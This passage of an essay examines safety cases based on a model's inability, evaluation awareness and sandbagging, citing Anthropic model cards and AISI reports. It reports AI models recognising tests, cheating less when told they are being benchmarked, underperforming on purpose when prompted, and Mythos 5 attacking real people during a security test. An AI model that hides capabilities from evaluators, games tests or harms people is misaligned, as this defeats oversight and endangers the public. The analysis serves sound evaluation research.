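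The Mythos Preview card shows how much effort this takes and how easily it goes wrong. Anthropic tested versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, improved its prompts after failures, and reported the highest score from several stages of training. Even so, it discovered that a software fault had given some models only a fifth of the working memory they should have had. Anthropic reran the affected tests for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, which did not change its conclusions. An outside group had so little time to test Mythos Preview on AI research that its results were only lower bounds.

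### What an argument from inability must show

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out the general form of these arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One kind, the argument from inability, is that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or a user tried. Others rely on safeguards that would contain a capable model, or on reasons to trust its behaviour.

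A convincing argument from inability has to establish several things:

- Every plausible route to the harm requires some ability that the model lacks.
- The test would detect that ability, with at least the d that the decision rule demands.
- Users could not supply the missing ability themselves.
- The model was trying.
- The conclusion will hold for as long as people use the model, despite better scaffolds and further training.

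The requirement about users is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's case on new weapons depends heavily on the model's poor judgement, which is a good reason to think the model won't be enough for a group without expertise. But the threshold also covers expert-backed teams, and the April card found that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much the model would speed up these teams, which is what matters in their case.

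As with crafts that only a group can keep going, the ability that matters here belongs to the expert and the model together.

An inability argument also becomes outdated sooner than most archaeological claims. If a developer improves a scaffold or users find a better way to divide up a task, the evidence that the model can't do the task may no longer apply, even though the model hasn't changed. Developers can address this by leaving a margin below the threshold and repeating the tests, or by switching to a safety case based on safeguards.

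### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators also have to establish that the model was trying, which is difficult if it can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, such as whether to break a rule to finish a task. Suspicion of being tested is a serious problem for these evaluations, because a model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse elsewhere. The implications for capability tests are less direct. Most people try harder in an examination because they know they are being tested. Suspicion lowers a model's capability score only if the model has some reason to do badly.

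According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report, models could sometimes underperform on purpose when researchers prompted them to, but AISI had found no evidence of models trying to do so unprompted. The summary dates from January, so it doesn't cover any of the Mythos models.

The figure of 96% also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. For that, we would need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, and did badly whenever it was suspicious, it would do badly almost everywhere and users would soon notice. If it did so in only 2% of real tasks, it could hide an ability from evaluators and still use it after release.

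A model may also consider that it is being tested without this affecting what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests and looked for cases where awareness of being tested seemed to shape an important choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or whether for better or worse.

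The direct way to find out is to change the model's belief and compare the results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, the added line can't have removed the model's ability to cheat, so the fall is an example of an unchanged capacity producing fewer traces.

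Evaluators could run the same comparison on capability tests by telling the model in some runs that a high score will lead to restrictions and in others that it won't. A lower score in the first condition would be strong evidence that the model was holding back. Equal scores would be weaker evidence of honest effort, because the model might not believe what it is told. Training the model further on correct answers, as in the auditing experiment, is a useful second check.

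The required d leaves little room for this problem. With a prior of 0.3 and an acceptable probability of 0.02, the total chance of missing the capability can be at most about 4.8%. A 5% chance that a capable model is successfully holding back would exceed that limit, even if the test had no other fault. Evaluators may also become less able to catch such a model by reading its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

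Test awareness undermines positive results much less. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This applies even more strongly to capabilities, because a model that carries out an attack in a simulation has shown that it can do the steps, whatever it believed about the victims.

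### Can anyone refute "cannot rule out"?

Critics of precautionary standards can fairly object that no developer will ever prove a model harmless. Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" is true of every model, just as archaeologists can't rule out that some early hominin wore feathers. If every model fails a standard, evaluators can't use it to tell which models are more dangerous.

Developers can answer the critics by stating an acceptable probability, t, that a model has the dangerous capability. If t is 0.02, a good enough test can bring the probability below it, and such a result shows that the phrase has a limit. Anthropic drew such a line in 2025, when it ruled out the need for the stronger safeguards on Sonnet 3.7 and for a still higher level on Opus 4, but it did not publish a probability for either. The critics still have a point about models that pass every available test. The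 developer of such a model has no failed test to cite as evidence that the capability is missing, so it has to find harder tests or admit that its safeguards are permanent.

Another complaint is that the phrase "could not rule out" invites exaggeration. A company that announces that its product may be too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Readers may take "could not rule out" to mean that the model has the capability. The decision rule makes this misunderstanding likely, because a developer with a threshold of 0.02 will take the same precautions whether the probability of the capability is 0.05 or 0.95. Publishing the estimated probability alongside the decision would let readers tell the difference.

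Developers also have a strong incentive to find that a capability is absent, because safeguards annoy customers and restricting a model reduces sales. Outsiders can best check whether a developer has exaggerated a capability when it leaves public traces. For example, software companies can confirm that a reported flaw exists, and independent groups can compare models' scores on attacks. Outsiders can do little to check a claim about biological weapons when the developer, for good reasons, keeps the details secret.

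The remaining objection is that outsiders can't check a judgement made by insiders, and Anthropic concedes much of it. The card for Mythos Preview says it is "inherently difficult" to show the basis for the decision on AI research, and that the most direct evidence, about which discoveries had improved the model, is the hardest to make public. The 18 people surveyed also share an employer, so surveying more of their colleagues would not remove any bias they share.

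Outside reviewers can reduce this problem without full publication. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic gave external reviewers additional details about the discoveries. But such access depends on the company, and it has not always led to a review. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some powers over the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

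Insiders could also make their judgement testable by recording predictions. Before staff use a new model, they could list the tasks that would change their minds if it completed them, and give a probability that it will complete each one within six months. An outside body could hold the list and score the predictions later. Staff whose estimates had been accurate for several models would deserve more trust on the next one. If the models had often surprised them, that would be a reason to raise p before the next test.
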